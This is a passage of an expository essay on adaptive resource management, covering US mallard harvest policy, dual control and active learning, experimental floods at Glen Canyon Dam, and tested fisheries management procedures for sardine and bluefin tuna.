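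Each spring, survey crews estimate how many breeding ducks there are and how many ponds, which ducks need to raise their young. Leg bands from shot birds show what share of the population hunters took. The Service then calculates which type of season would produce the largest total harvest over the long run for each combination of mallard and pond numbers. In the Mississippi Flyway, one of four migration routes used as hunting regions, a restrictive season lasts 30 days with a limit of three ducks a day. A moderate season lasts 45 days and a liberal one 60, both with a limit of six ducks a day.

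The result is a policy in table form. Here is part of the one for the 2025 season in the Mississippi and Central Flyways, from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024):

| Mallards (millions) | 3 million ponds | 4 million | 5 million | 6 million | 7 million | 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | closed | closed | closed | closed | restrictive | restrictive |
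| 4 | closed | closed | closed | restrictive | restrictive | moderate |
| 4.5 | closed | restrictive | restrictive | restrictive | liberal | liberal |
| 5 | restrictive | restrictive | moderate | liberal | liberal | liberal |
| 5.5 | restrictive | moderate | liberal | liberal | liberal | liberal |
| 6 | liberal | liberal | liberal | liberal | liberal | liberal |

The 2024 survey found 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds, so the choice was a liberal season. With that many ponds, the table would have prescribed a moderate season only if the mallard count had fallen to about 5 million.

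Some of the table comes from negotiation. In 2003, the Flyway Councils, through which the states take part in the process, asked the Service to rule out closed seasons whenever there were at least 5.5 million mallards. When the Service later stopped counting Alaskan birds in this population, it first lowered the threshold to 5.25 million. Simulations then showed that closures would become 70% more frequent at that threshold, so the Service settled on 4.75 million.

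The programme also has a long delay between counting and hunting. The Service now sets each season in the autumn of the previous year, so the 2025 season is based on counts from spring 2024, with a whole hunting season in between. The table above applies only if that intervening season was liberal, and separate tables cover the other cases. According to the Service, simulations suggested that deciding earlier would make no major difference to performance.

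In 2020 and 2021, the pandemic prevented the main survey, and the Service used predictions instead. Its estimate of 8.62 million mallards for 2021 had a standard error of 1.43 million, compared with 0.25 million for the 2024 count. The Service left the model weights unchanged because it had no observations to compare with the predictions.

Recent seasons have remained liberal. Wildfowl, a hunting magazine, reported that the Service was expected to recommend liberal seasons in all four flyways for 2026–27, and Ducks Unlimited, a wetland conservation group, expects the same for 2027–28. Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026) covers the status report that the Service released in September. A liberal season can still follow a 33-year low because, in the 2025 table, a count of 6 million is enough for one at any number of ponds shown. Speakers at the Ducks Unlimited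 event blamed the decline on drought and habitat loss rather than hunting.

A rule from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) also changes the legal procedure, replacing the annual regulations with a memorandum every three years. The Service will still decide harvest levels every year, and will update the memorandum early if its decision frameworks require a change.

### What the programme has learned

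All four models started with 25% of the weight in 1995, as Koons, Riecke and colleagues (2022) confirm in *A niche for null models in adaptive resource management*. By 2019, the additive models had 72% and the compensatory models 28%. Grouped by density dependence instead, the models with weak density dependence had more than 99%.

Over 24 annual updates, the odds in favour of additive mortality rose from even to about 2.6 to 1, so an average year's count was only about 4% more likely under the additive models than under the compensatory ones. For density dependence in reproduction, the corresponding figure was at least 21%. The programme therefore learned a good deal about reproduction but much less about whether mortality was additive, the question that had caused most of the argument.

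One probable reason is that every season from 1998 to 2023 was liberal. The Service acknowledges that it has no experience with the current moderate and restrictive options and estimates their effects partly from prior beliefs. This is passive learning, where managers take the action that looks best and learn what they can from the results. They could choose some actions in order to learn more, but this has its own drawbacks.

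The Service has learned more about actions it did try. In 2002 it allowed hunting seasons to start earlier and end later, and expected this to raise the harvest rate of mid-continent mallards by about 0.02. It now estimates the increase at 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.006. The Service cautions that a reliable estimate would need an experiment with controls and random assignment.

Koons and colleagues raise a more serious doubt by comparing the models' forecasts for 1996 to 2019 with those of a simple rule, that next year's population will equal this year's. The rule's typical error equalled that of the top-weighted model, and its systematic bias was less than a sixth as large. They also suggest that the evidence for additive mortality may be an artefact, because none of the four models allowed natural survival to depend on population density. Scott Boomer, a co-author, is also a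 principal author of the Service's reports, so the criticism comes partly from inside the programme.

The simple rule works well partly because mallard numbers don't usually change much in a year. It is a useful benchmark, as Koons and colleagues propose, but a poor guide to setting hunting seasons, because its prediction for next year's population doesn't depend on how many ducks hunters shoot.

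By its report for the 2024 season, the Service had replaced the four models with a single integrated population model, which combines the survey, banding and harvest data. This model estimates how strongly hunting affects survival and how strongly density affects reproduction, instead of choosing between two extremes for each. The latest reports therefore give no model weights for mid-continent mallards, but managers still revise their beliefs every year.

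### The forecast trap

Weighting models by how well they forecast may mislead managers if the best forecaster can be useless for decisions. The ecologist Carl Boettiger argued in *The forecast trap* (2022), using examples from fisheries, that choosing the model with the most accurate forecasts can produce worse outcomes. Managers may grow more confident while the fish stock or the catch declines, because their actions agree with the best available model.

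An invented fishery shows how this can happen. Suppose a stock of N tonnes grows each year by rN(1 − N/K), where r is the growth rate at very low numbers and K is the size at which an unfished stock stops growing. The stock is now at 20 tonnes, and the manager has two models, neither of them correct:

| | r | K | Predicted growth at 20 tonnes | Stock that gives the largest lasting catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
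| Truth | 0.50 | 100 | 8.0 | 50 |
| Small-stock model | 0.80 | 40 | 8.0 | 20 |
| Large-stock model | 0.55 | 100 | 8.8 | 50 |

The small-stock model's forecasts are exactly right when the stock is 20 tonnes, and more accurate than the other model's when it is between 18 and 22. According to the small-stock model, the stock is already at its most productive size, so the manager catches 8 tonnes a year and the stock stays the same size. If the yearly counts have a typical error of 2 tonnes, 20 years of updating will on average raise this model's weight from 0.5 to about 0.83.

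The large-stock model leads to better decisions even though its forecasts are worse. Under this model, the manager should stop fishing until the stock reaches 50 tonnes, which takes about three years. The true growth then allows a catch of 12.5 tonnes a year, 56% more than before, and the extra catch makes up for the three lost years in less than six. A manager who follows the small-stock model never observes the stock at 50 tonnes, and so never gets the data that would reveal the model's error.

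Adaptive management doesn't automatically avoid this trap, because Bayes' theorem updates the weight on each model only according to its accuracy for the conditions that occurred. Managers can keep a broader set of models, as Boettiger recommends, and compare the action each model implies before discarding it. In this fishery, the two models' forecasts differ by less than a tonne, but one implies continuing as before and the other implies a closure.

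### Compared with receding-horizon control and reinforcement learning

Like a receding-horizon controller, the mallard programme replans after each step. Each year, the Service calculates a policy for the indefinite future as though its beliefs about ducks will not change again. It then uses one cell of the resulting table, collects new data and recalculates the whole table. The full policy includes the procedure for making the next table, so a reviewer who approved only the 2025 table would have approved just one output of that policy.

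Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its policy by trying actions and receiving rewards. The program can practise in a simulator, study historical records or act in the real world. Chapman and colleagues compare it with adaptive management, and receding-horizon control can be added to the comparison:

| | Adaptive management of mallards | Receding-horizon control, basic form | Model-free reinforcement learning |
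|---|---|---|---|
| What it optimises | Total harvest over the long run, allowing for uncertainty about the population | Predicted cost over a finite horizon, under one model | Expected total reward |
| What it learns | Which models or parameter values predict best | Only the current state | Which actions lead to high rewards |
| How often it acts | Once a year | From many times a second to every few minutes | As often as the task requires, usually after a very large number of practice decisions |

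Chapman and colleagues see reinforcement learning as a way to avoid the simplifications that managers had to accept on the Tallapoosa. It can handle many more variables and possible actions than dynamic programming, the method behind the mallard table. It may also help where the system itself is changing, as duck habitat is changing with the climate, though they don't claim it solves this problem. They present all of this as promising but unproven.

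The small number of real decisions is a serious obstacle to model-free learning. One computer program that Chapman and colleagues describe learned to play 49 Atari video games through millions of practice decisions. The mallard programme has made about 30 real decisions since 1995, nearly all of them the same. A computer program for setting duck seasons would therefore have to learn mostly in a simulator, whose designers would have to decide how simulated ducks respond to hunting. The program wouldn't estimate a model itself, but the simulator would still contain one. If the designers assumed compensatory mortality, the program would learn to recommend long seasons.

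Training on many different simulators reduces this dependence. Chapman and colleagues recommend it because programs trained in a single environment often fail when small details change. But choosing the simulators is much like choosing the rival models in step 3 of the cycle. The main difference is that adaptive managers state how much they believe each model and revise those weights in public.

Chapman and colleagues also ask how to oversee a program that keeps learning while it manages a real system. One option is to stop it from learning once it is in use. Its policy is then fixed and easier to test, but the program can't correct its mistakes. Even a fixed policy may be hard to inspect. With only two inputs, such as mallards and ponds, a reviewer could print the program's choices as a table and compare them with the Service's. But reinforcement learning is attractive for problems with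 dozens of inputs, and a table covering all of them would be too large to read.

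## Acting in order to learn

The mallard programme revises its beliefs every year, but it doesn't choose any season in order to find something out. A receding-horizon controller has a similar limitation, because it usually computes each plan as though it would never measure again. Replanning of this kind is not yet full feedback. We can separate three planners by what they expect to observe:

- A *fixed planner* chooses all its actions at the start and never looks again.
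- An *ordinary replanner* looks again after each action, but makes every plan as if it never will.
- A *dual planner* knows, while it is planning, that it will learn from the results and change its later actions to suit.

The mallard programme falls between the ordinary replanner and the dual planner, because its managers plan for future counts but not for changes in their own beliefs.

### A trial worth making

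Suppose a manager has a safe action that yields 10 a year. A new action yields either 14 or 4 a year, with equal probability, and trying it for one year would reveal which.

The ordinary replanner calculates that the new action yields an average of 9 a year, while the safe action yields 10. Over ten years, it expects 100 from the safe action, 90 from the new action, and 99 from one year of the new action followed by nine years of the safe one. It therefore takes the safe action. A year later it recalculates, but it has learned nothing about the new action, so it chooses the safe action again. It never tries the new action, and it never sees evidence that this was a mistake, because it expects 10 every year and gets 10.

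The dual planner considers trying the new action once, then keeping it if it yields 14 and going back if it yields 4. This plan can't be written as a fixed sequence because the later actions depend on the first result. The first year yields 9 on average, and each later year yields 12, the average of 14 and 10. Compared with never trying the new action, the planner gives up 1 in the first year and gains 2 in each later year, on average. The expected total over ten years is 117 instead of 100, and the trial raises the expected total even if only two years remain.

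The trial has value only because its result can change the decision. Suppose a year of monitoring identifies the right case 80% of the time. After a good result, the new action has an expected yield of 12, so the manager adopts it; otherwise, the manager stays with the safe action. If there are no further trials, the gain falls from 2 a year to 1. At 60% accuracy, even a good result raises the new action's expected yield only to 10, no better than the safe action, so a single trial has no value.

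Now suppose that in the bad case the new action yields 4 in its first year and destroys the resource. Over ten years the trial leads to a total of either 140 or 4, which averages 72, against 100 for the safe action. Over T years the comparison is 7T + 2 against 10T, so the trial is not worth making at any horizon. A longer future makes a reversible trial more attractive and a destructive one less so. The table gives the probability of the good case at which a trial breaks even:

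| Years remaining | If the manager can go back | If the bad case destroys the resource |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 43% | 67% |
| 10 | 13% | 71% |
| 20 | 7% | 71% |

A manager who can divide the resource can limit the loss by testing on only part of it. If the trial covers a tenth, the bad case destroys only that tenth, and the ten-year average with even odds is about 113. This assumes that the damage doesn't spread and that the tenth responds like the rest.

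### Steering and finding out

The Soviet engineer A. A. Feldbaum called this problem *dual control* in a series of papers that began in 1960. Each action both steers the system and affects how much the planner will know later. As *Real-time Algorithm for Self-Reflective Model Predictive Control* (2016) explains, Feldbaum's planner minimises expected cost while allowing for the fact that its future estimates will be only as good as its future measurements. Standard model predictive control instead relies on *certainty equivalence*, optimising as though its present estimates were exact.

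Treating the estimates as exact is the best policy in the special case where the dynamics are linear and known, the costs are quadratic, the shocks simply add to the state and nothing limits the actions. In the 20% example, the best rule is −0.794x with or without shocks. The planner learns the same amount from every action in this case, so an ordinary replanner and a dual planner behave identically.

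The difference returns when the planner isn't sure how strongly its actions work. Suppose an action u is equally likely to move the gap by 0.5u or 1.5u. To minimise the expected square of the next gap, the planner should apply −0.96x, instead of the −1.2x it would apply if it treated the average effect as certain. This caution also slows its learning. At a gap of 0.1 it applies about −0.1, so the next gaps expected under the two possible effects are only 0.1 apart, a difference the planner can hardly detect among shocks with a standard deviation of 1. An action of 2 gives as much information as 400 actions of 0.1. But when the gap is zero, the planner can learn only by disturbing a system that is on target, and an action of 2 raises the expected square of the next gap from 1 to 6.

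### Why exact dual control is rare

An exact dual planner must include its beliefs in the state. In the trial example there are only three possible beliefs about the new action (untested, good and bad), so we can solve it by hand. The mallard problem is harder because four model weights, in steps of 1%, have 176,851 possible combinations, and each would need its own table of seasons. The Service would also have to calculate how likely the weights are to move from one combination to another each season. If the unknown is a continuous quantity, such as a growth rate, the belief is a probability distribution and no finite table covers every case.

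Engineers therefore use approximations. Self-reflective model predictive control minimises the performance the controller is predicted to lose because of noisy measurements. Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2020), in *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control*, keep a set of parameter values that fit the data so far and add a predicted worst-case cost to the objective. The controller then explores mainly where its uncertainty affects performance most, while keeping states and actions within their limits for every parameter value in the set. That guarantee assumes that the dynamics are linear and don't change, and that disturbances stay within a known bound. *Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) addresses more complicated systems.

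### Passive and active adaptive management

Ecologists have been aware of the same problem since Walters and Hilborn wrote about it in 1978. *Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) cites their paper for the trade-off between actions expected to improve the system and actions expected to improve knowledge of it.

The two ways of handling it are usually called *passive* and *active* adaptive management, but ecologists have defined these terms in different ways. Under a 1990 definition, passive managers improve a single model over time and active managers test several rival models at once, so the mallard programme would count as active. Westgate and colleagues prefer a later definition, in which managers are active only if they choose actions partly to reduce their uncertainty. The later definition makes the mallard programme passive and fits the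 distinction between the ordinary replanner and the dual planner much better.

Active management isn't always the better choice. A manager has no reason to pay for more information that would hardly improve the results. Westgate and colleagues also cite McCarthy and Possingham (2007) for the point that passive management can sometimes provide useful information at a lower financial cost.

### The Glen Canyon floods

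Since 1996, the US government has released nine experimental floods from Glen Canyon Dam, just upstream of the Grand Canyon. The dam, which dates from 1963, traps most of the Colorado River's sand in its reservoir, Lake Powell. According to the US Geological Survey page *High-Flow Experiments on the Colorado River*, the river below the dam now carries at most a fifth of the sand it used to. Everyday flows wear away the sandbars, which provide campsites and habitat and supply the sand that shields archaeological sites. Most new sand comes from two tributaries below the dam. A flood of a few days can lift this sand from the riverbed and leave it on the bars, but it can also wash the sand out of the canyon.

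The planners of the first flood, in March 1996, thought that high water alone would pick up the sediment they needed. A Park Service coordinator told KJZZ (2016), an Arizona radio station, that the flood was only a partial success. The sandbars grew in the first few days and then eroded over the next 6 to 12 months, according to Fondriest's *A Balancing Act In The Grand Canyon*. Scientists concluded that a flood should follow storms that bring in fresh sand, and they tested this in November 2004 and March 2008.

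The 2008 flood reached about 41,500 cubic feet per second and lasted about 60 hours. *Sandbar response in Marble and Grand Canyons, Arizona* reports that nearly every measured bar grew, and that the bars were as large as or larger than after the earlier floods. The river also held more sand than before, as the hypothesis required. But there is only one dam and one such river, so nobody could run a control. Westgate and colleagues point out that researchers have to compare rival models of the river with what happened after each release.

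In 2012 the Interior Department turned the lesson into a protocol, under which managers consider a flood once enough sand has built up. The department had released five autumn floods under it by 2018. Drought then left the reservoir too low for floods in the prescribed season. Low winter releases also left more sand in place until spring, so managers tried a spring flood on 24–27 April 2023. Grams, Topping and colleagues (2025) found in *Implementation of controlled floods for sediment management on the Colorado River* that it built bars as well as or better than floods under the old timetable. Under a 2024 revision, managers count sand over a whole year and can postpone an autumn flood until spring.

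The floods reduce hydropower because much of the water bypasses the turbines. The year's total release stays the same, so water released early can't generate power later, when it may be worth more. Argonne National Laboratory put the cost of all experimental releases from 1997 to 2005 at more than $23 million, although they made money in some years. Experiments can be much cheaper. Argonne's *Financial Analysis of the 2018 Glen Canyon Dam Bug Flow Experiment* gives a cost of about $165,000 for a summer of steady weekend flows, which keep aquatic insects' eggs from drying out.

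Managers have not released a flood since 2023. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dam, lists proposals for autumn 2024, spring 2025 and autumn 2025 in its *LTEMP Experiments Update* (2025), none of which went ahead. Officials said they decided against the spring 2025 flood because of work on the dam and in the river. One physical problem is cavitation, in which collapsing vapour bubbles damage the dam's outlet pipes. Slides from the US–Mexican water commission (IBWC 2025) list cavitation at low reservoir levels among the discoveries of 2023 and 2024. The floods pass through these pipes, so the managers learned about the dam as well as the river.

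The Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Program* attributes the cancellation of the autumn 2025 flood mainly to a lapse in government funding, which restricted staff and monitoring. By then the floods served as both experiments and maintenance. Limited monitoring is a good reason to cancel an experiment, and it also makes unexpected harm harder for managers to notice. It is a weaker reason to cancel maintenance, because a flood moves the same sand whether or not anyone measures it.

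By September 2026 there was again enough sand for a flood. KUNC's *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump administration privileges hydropower over ecosystems* (2026) reported that a flood that autumn was highly unlikely, although the final decision had not been made. It also reported that a typical sandbar was smaller than in 2016. In October, heavy rain raised the river to at least 21,000 cubic feet per second, according to KJZZ's *Heavy rain boosts Colorado River in Grand Canyon to highest water level* (2026). This was the river's highest flow since the 2023 flood, but only about half that of the 2008 flood.

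### Experimenting on a protected resource

One objection to such experiments is that they may harm part of the system that managers have a duty to protect, and Westgate and colleagues note that this makes active management controversial. Power customers also pay for knowledge that mostly benefits other people. *Adaptive Management*, the Interior Department's guide (Williams and Brown, 2012), lists many managers' aversion to risk among the obstacles to adaptive management. But caution is right if failure could destroy the resource, as in the second version of the trial.

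According to the same guide, a distinguishing feature of adaptive management is that managers use their actions as experiments, so long as the purpose is better management. Its criteria are whether there is substantial uncertainty, whether managers can realistically reduce it, and whether doing so would improve their decisions. The early floods did well on all three. They were about half the size of ordinary spring floods before the dam, and managers used the first one's disappointing result to improve the timing of later ones.

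It is less clear whether another flood would improve decisions now. At a meeting in August 2026, Reclamation's regional director asked what the programme could do if the outlet pipes remained unavailable for a while. If managers can't act on a result, the trial in the example is simply a loss of 1, and a flood's only benefit is the sand it moves.

The example also favours caution by assuming that the safe action will yield 10 forever. Managers of the Grand Canyon have no such option, because its sandbars shrink without floods. If the safe yield in the example dropped below 9, even the ordinary replanner would switch to the new action, but it would have lost the years before the switch.

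A related decision about fish shows that the word "safe" can mislead. Smallmouth bass from Lake Powell threaten the humpback chub, a protected native fish, and they breed when the river is warm. In 2024 and 2025, the Bureau of Reclamation released cold water from deep in the lake, and the evidence suggests that fewer young bass survived. Replacement power for those years cost $19 million and $6.5 million, according to a meeting summary that the bureau produced with AI and marked as subject to errors (Bureau of Reclamation, 2026). The bureau decided against a third year, which, with the lake at a record low, might have cost as much as $40 million, according to *Feds nix Grand Canyon fish protection flows*.

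Concern about the power supply was reasonable, but ending the releases was probably the riskier choice for the chub, even though it looked like a return to normal operations. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental and Management Plan* warns that if the bass become established below the dam, efforts to control them would probably fail.

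## Testing a rule before adopting it: fisheries

The managers of Glen Canyon Dam debate each flood separately, while several fisheries commissions have tried to have most of the debate once, in advance. They adopt a *management procedure*, a policy that fully specifies which data to collect, how to analyse them and what catch limit results. Scientists test the procedure on simulated fish populations before anyone applies it to a real fishery. This is probably the most developed practice of reviewing a policy instead of a plan.

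The central rule of a procedure can fit on one line. Punt, Butterworth and colleagues, in *Management strategy evaluation*, a guide to testing such procedures, give the formula that US managers used for Pacific sardine from 1998 to 2012:

catch limit = (biomass − 150,000 t) × fraction × 0.87

Biomass is the estimated weight of all sardines at least a year old. The fraction varied between 5% and 15% with sea temperature, and 0.87 is the estimated share of the stock in US waters. With a biomass of 400,000 t and a fraction of 10%, the limit was (400,000 − 150,000) × 0.10 × 0.87 = 21,750 t. Nobody could fish when biomass was 150,000 t or less, and the limit could never exceed 200,000 t.

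### The seven steps

Fisheries scientists call the testing *management strategy evaluation*. A more general name is *closed-loop testing*, because each simulated catch changes the simulated stock, which changes the next simulated data, which change the next catch. Punt and colleagues divide the work into seven steps:

1. Agree on objectives and turn each into a number that a simulation can report. "Avoid overfishing" might become a chance of at most 5% a year that the stock falls below 20% of its unfished size.
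2. List the uncertainties that the procedure must cope with, including those about the fishery and its managers as well as the fish.
3. Build *operating models*, which stand in for the real world during the test. Each one describes the fish, the fleet and the way people collect data.
4. Choose the models' parameters, ideally by fitting them to data from the real fishery.
5. Pick candidate procedures that people could realistically carry out.
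6. Simulate every candidate under every operating model.
7. Summarise the results so that decision-makers can compare the candidates.

The mallard programme also had rival models, but it used them to calculate each season's hunting rules. A closed-loop test uses models to find a rule's weaknesses, and the rule itself may contain no model. South Africa's sardine fishery, for example, takes a constant proportion of the abundance estimated by the latest survey, within certain limits.

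An invented fishery shows what a test can reveal. Suppose a stock of N thousand tonnes grows by rN(1 − N/100) a year and now stands at 50. Nobody knows the growth rate r. Scientists consider 0.5 and 0.3 equally plausible, and 0.15 unlikely but possible. There are three candidates, and each sets a first-year catch of 10:

| Candidate | r = 0.5 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 10 every year | Stock settles at 72, catch 10 | No fish left in year 13 | No fish left in year 8 |
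| Catch 20% of the stock | Stock settles at 60, catch 12 | Stock settles at 33, catch 6.7 | Stock dwindles towards zero |
| Catch a third of the stock above 20 | Stock settles at 57, catch 12.3 | Stock settles at 42, catch 7.3 | Stock settles at 29, catch 3.1 |

Punt and colleagues call trials with the two plausible growth rates *reference* trials, and decision-makers base their choice mainly on these. The trial with the unlikely rate is a *robustness* trial, which checks whether a candidate rule still performs acceptably when conditions are worse than expected. Here the reference trials rule out the fixed catch, and the robustness trial then shows the weakness of the 20% rule.

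### Why a fixed catch looks too risky

If scientists projected a constant catch of 10 and weighted the two plausible growth rates equally, they would report a 50% chance that the stock will disappear within 13 years. Under either feedback rule that chance is zero, even though the first year's catch is the same. This is why Punt and colleagues say that a simple risk assessment, which projects unchanging regulations, overestimates the risk. It ignores how managers will respond when future data show the stock declining. The vehicle forecasts that left out the vehicle's own replanning had the same flaw.

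The argument works only if the managers will actually cut the catch. With r at 0.3, the 20% rule eventually lowers the catch from 10 to 6.7. If the government gives in to the fleet and keeps the limit at 10, the projection that assumed a fixed catch is the correct one.

### Putting errors into the test

So far the invented managers have known the exact size of the stock. In a proper test, the operating model produces survey data with realistic errors, and the procedure may use only those data. If surveys of a stock of 50 can give any figure from 40 to 60, the 20% rule sets catches between 8 and 12, while the rule with a cut-off at 20 sets them between 6.7 and 13.3. The cut-off rule protects the stock better but gives fishers a less steady income, and the scientists can't decide for them which matters more. Many procedures limit how far the catch may change from one year to the next. South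 Africa's hake and rock lobster procedures limit the change to 5% or 10%, but managers override the limit if the stock is clearly declining.

Punt and colleagues want the test to include other uncertainties besides survey error. Births and deaths vary from year to year. The model's parameters may be wrong, and so may its structure, for example if two separate stocks share the same waters. The assessment that turns raw data into an estimate of the stock can also have errors, including a lasting bias. Finally, fishers may catch more than the limit, or politicians may set a different limit from the one the rule gives. In some fisheries, this last kind of uncertainty has outweighed all the others.

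Testing the whole procedure, including the stock assessment, can take a lot of computing. For pollock in the Gulf of Alaska, 100 simulations of 45 years each took more than three weeks on a fast desktop computer. Analysts often save time by skipping the assessment and adding random error to the simulated stock's true size. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises European governments on fisheries, reviewed 18 evaluations and found that only four had tested the actual assessment. In a separate comparison, it found that the shortcut and the full test favoured different rules. A reviewer who accepts a test of a simplified procedure may therefore approve the wrong rule.

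There are also usually too many combinations of uncertainties for analysts to run a trial of each one. The International Whaling Commission, which has used trials to choose procedures since the late 1980s, has its scientists rank the plausibility of each hypothesis as high, medium or low. A trial takes the lowest rank of any hypothesis in it, and the commission ignores trials ranked low. These ranks almost always come from expert judgement.

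The final choice is political, and people want to see how each candidate procedure performs on each objective. Decision-makers could in principle weight the objectives and use a formula to choose, but Punt and colleagues know of no procedure in use that was chosen this way. South African scientists have also let decision-makers manage simulated stocks themselves, with only the data they would have in reality.

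### When the tested rule no longer fits

The sardine formula used temperatures measured at a pier in La Jolla, California. It would have kept producing catch limits with these readings, but by 2013 scientists had found that they no longer followed the same trends as most measurements farther offshore, and that another temperature series predicted the number of young sardines better.

A good procedure defines in advance the *exceptional circumstances* in which managers may set aside its output. Usually these are cases where new data fall outside the range that the simulations produced. Punt and colleagues recommend that every procedure include such a provision, along with scheduled reviews. They think the older idea that a procedure could run on "autopilot" for many years is likely to be flawed. Neither of their two case studies, the sardine fishery and the hunt for bowhead whales by indigenous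 people in Alaska and Russia, had a provision for exceptional circumstances.

Scheduled reviews can also confirm a procedure. In 2007, scientists examined whether the bowhead whales belonged to two stocks instead of one. They simulated the existing procedure under both hypotheses and found that its performance hardly changed, so they kept it without having to settle how many stocks there were.

The procedure must also specify what happens if the data stop coming. Under the whaling commission's procedure for commercial hunting, the catch limit falls to zero if no new survey arrives within a set time. This gives the countries that want to hunt a reason to pay for surveys.

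### Southern bluefin tuna

Southern bluefin tuna live for decades and fetch very high prices. By about 2011, fishing had reduced their spawning stock to roughly 5% of its unfished level. An earlier attempt to develop a procedure was set back by the discovery that past catches were larger than recorded, an uncertainty the analysts had not included at first.

In 2011, the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) adopted the Bali Procedure. It set catch limits from two measures of abundance: longline boats' catch per unit effort (the number of fish caught for a given number of hooks) and an aerial survey of young tuna off southern Australia. The commission had asked for a 70% chance that the stock would recover to 20% of its unfished level by 2035.

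Then the aerial survey ended, and the procedure no longer had the data it had been tested with. In 2019, the commission replaced it with the Cape Town Procedure, which has three data series:

- **Longline catch rates.** These are cheap to collect, but they can change because the fleet fishes differently and not because there are more fish.
- **Gene tagging of young fish.** Scientists take a tissue sample from two-year-old tuna and release them, then look for the same DNA in the following year's catch. If they tag 5,000 fish and find 25 of them among 10,000 caught later, there were about 5,000 × 10,000 / 25, or 2 million, fish of that age.
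- **Close-kin data on adults.** Scientists use DNA to look for parents and offspring, and for half-siblings, among the fish they sample. The more adults there are, the less often two sampled fish are closely related.

The stock has since come close to its new target, a 50% chance of exceeding 30% of the unfished level by 2035. According to CCSBT, the latest estimate is 28% (range 21–37%), up from 23% (21–29%) in the 2023 assessment, and the stock is now projected to meet the target by 2028. The two ranges overlap, so the rise since 2023 is much less certain than the recovery since 2011. No one can say how much of the recovery is due to the procedure, because there is no second stock that the commission managed without one. This case does show that countries can follow a tested rule for more than a decade and replace it when its data run out.

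The latest decision also tested the exceptional-circumstances provision. The longline catch rate for 2025 was so high that the commission's scientists declared it exceptional. A high catch rate can be a sign of a growing stock, but if it has another cause, a rule that responds by raising the limit can raise it much too far. The scientists considered the upward trend, judged the risk to the stock low and left their earlier advice unchanged. The commission then set a limit of 23,647 t a year for 2027–2029, up 3,000 t from the previous three years.

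### Western Atlantic bluefin tuna

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) adopted a procedure for the eastern and western stocks of Atlantic bluefin tuna in 2022. The western catch limit was 2,726 t a year for 2023–2025 (NOAA Fisheries, 2025). For 2026–2028, the procedure gave 2,568 t a year, a cut of about 6%.

The commission's scientists could not agree on whether circumstances were exceptional. In November 2025, the commission adopted a text recognising that in such a case the procedure's limit "shall be used" (ICCAT, 2025). The text then sets a limit of 3,081.6 t, 13% above the old one.

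That figure is exactly 120% of 2,568 t. Under the commission's protocol, a total catch of up to 120% of the procedure's limit does not count as an exceptional circumstance. This provision applies to catches, so nobody has to reconsider the procedure if boats modestly exceed the limit. The members used this margin to set a higher limit, which left no margin for overshooting. Accordingly, the text states that any yearly catch above 3,081.6 t will be an exceptional circumstance.

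In a press release, ICCAT (2025) described the new limits as based on the current management procedure, which is true only in that they are the procedure's output multiplied by 1.2. The Log's *U.S. Wins Historic Bluefin Tuna Quota Increase at ICCAT Meeting* credits American negotiators for the US increase of 231 t, the largest single-year gain in the history of the country's bluefin fishery.

Three years of catches 20% above the procedure's limit may not do the stock much harm, and a robust procedure could compensate later by setting lower limits. The problem for a reviewer is that the policy in force is now the procedure plus whatever the members can agree to add. Scientists could test such a policy too, and Punt and colleagues list decision-makers adjusting or ignoring advice among the uncertainties that any test should consider.

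A further dispute began in January 2026, when the United States wrote that it would still report its recreational catch of western bluefin but would no longer count it towards its quota of 1,572 t. In replies included in ICCAT's *Letter from the United States Delegation regarding recreational catches* (2026), Canada, the European Union and Japan objected that the procedure assumes a limit on all catches. Canada added that leaving out recreational fishing would invalidate the test results. According to Japan, American anglers caught 451 t in 2024. If they did so again while every country used its full quota, the total would be about 3,530 t, or 38% more than the procedure's limit.

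The European Union argued that this would trigger the exceptional-circumstances protocol, and that the United States would have to deduct any excess from its quota the next year. The commission's secretariat also disagreed with the American reading but said it has no authority to interpret the rules.

The commission met again in November 2026. Europa Press' *La Xunta destaca que los acuerdos del ICCAT dan "estabilidad"*, which covers the results for Spanish fleets, reports that the eastern bluefin limit stayed at 48,403 t and that an updated procedure raised the limit for northern albacore, another tuna, to 50,000 t. It doesn't mention western bluefin. The 2025 text requires the western limits for 2029–2031 to follow the procedure "strictly", but the commission is due to review the procedure by 2028 and may revise it first.

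For southern bluefin, the scientists declared the circumstances exceptional but kept the catch limit the rule had set. For western bluefin, they made no such finding, and the commission changed the limit anyway. A provision for exceptional circumstances can specify when to reconsider a rule, but it can't stop people from overriding it at other times.

### "Ignorance disguised as mathematics"?

In a 2009 paper on management strategy evaluation, the fisheries scientists Marie-Joëlle Rochet and Jake Rice were concerned that the results depend heavily on the probability distributions and models that analysts choose, especially for rare disasters. They were also concerned that precise-looking risk estimates could hide how little anyone knows.

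If a fish stock has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing in each simulation, 100 simulations will miss a collapse about 90% of the time. Analysts can run more simulations, but they still have to decide how much weight to give each model. Suppose the stock collapses one time in ten under a pessimistic model and never under the others. The overall risk of collapse is 0.1% if the pessimistic model has a weight of 1%, and 0.5% if it has a weight of 5%. The data may not be good enough to show which weight is right.

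Butterworth and colleagues replied in 2010. They accepted that analysts must represent uncertainty carefully, and said that the difficulty of estimating small probabilities was already well known. But they saw the tests mainly as a way to compare procedures, not to measure absolute risk. They also opposed relying on expert judgement to adjust the advice every year, because the experts may react to noise. They thought judgement belonged in the periodic reviews, where people can reconsider the whole procedure.

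The reply is convincing about how the tests are used, but comparisons can fail too. In the invented fishery, anyone who left out the slowest growth rate would see little wrong with the 20% rule. Punt and colleagues, who include Butterworth, also concede much to the critics. They warn against requirements such as keeping the yearly chance of overfishing to 0.1%, and say that a badly done evaluation is likely to be less useful than the traditional method of making one best assessment and giving advice case by case.

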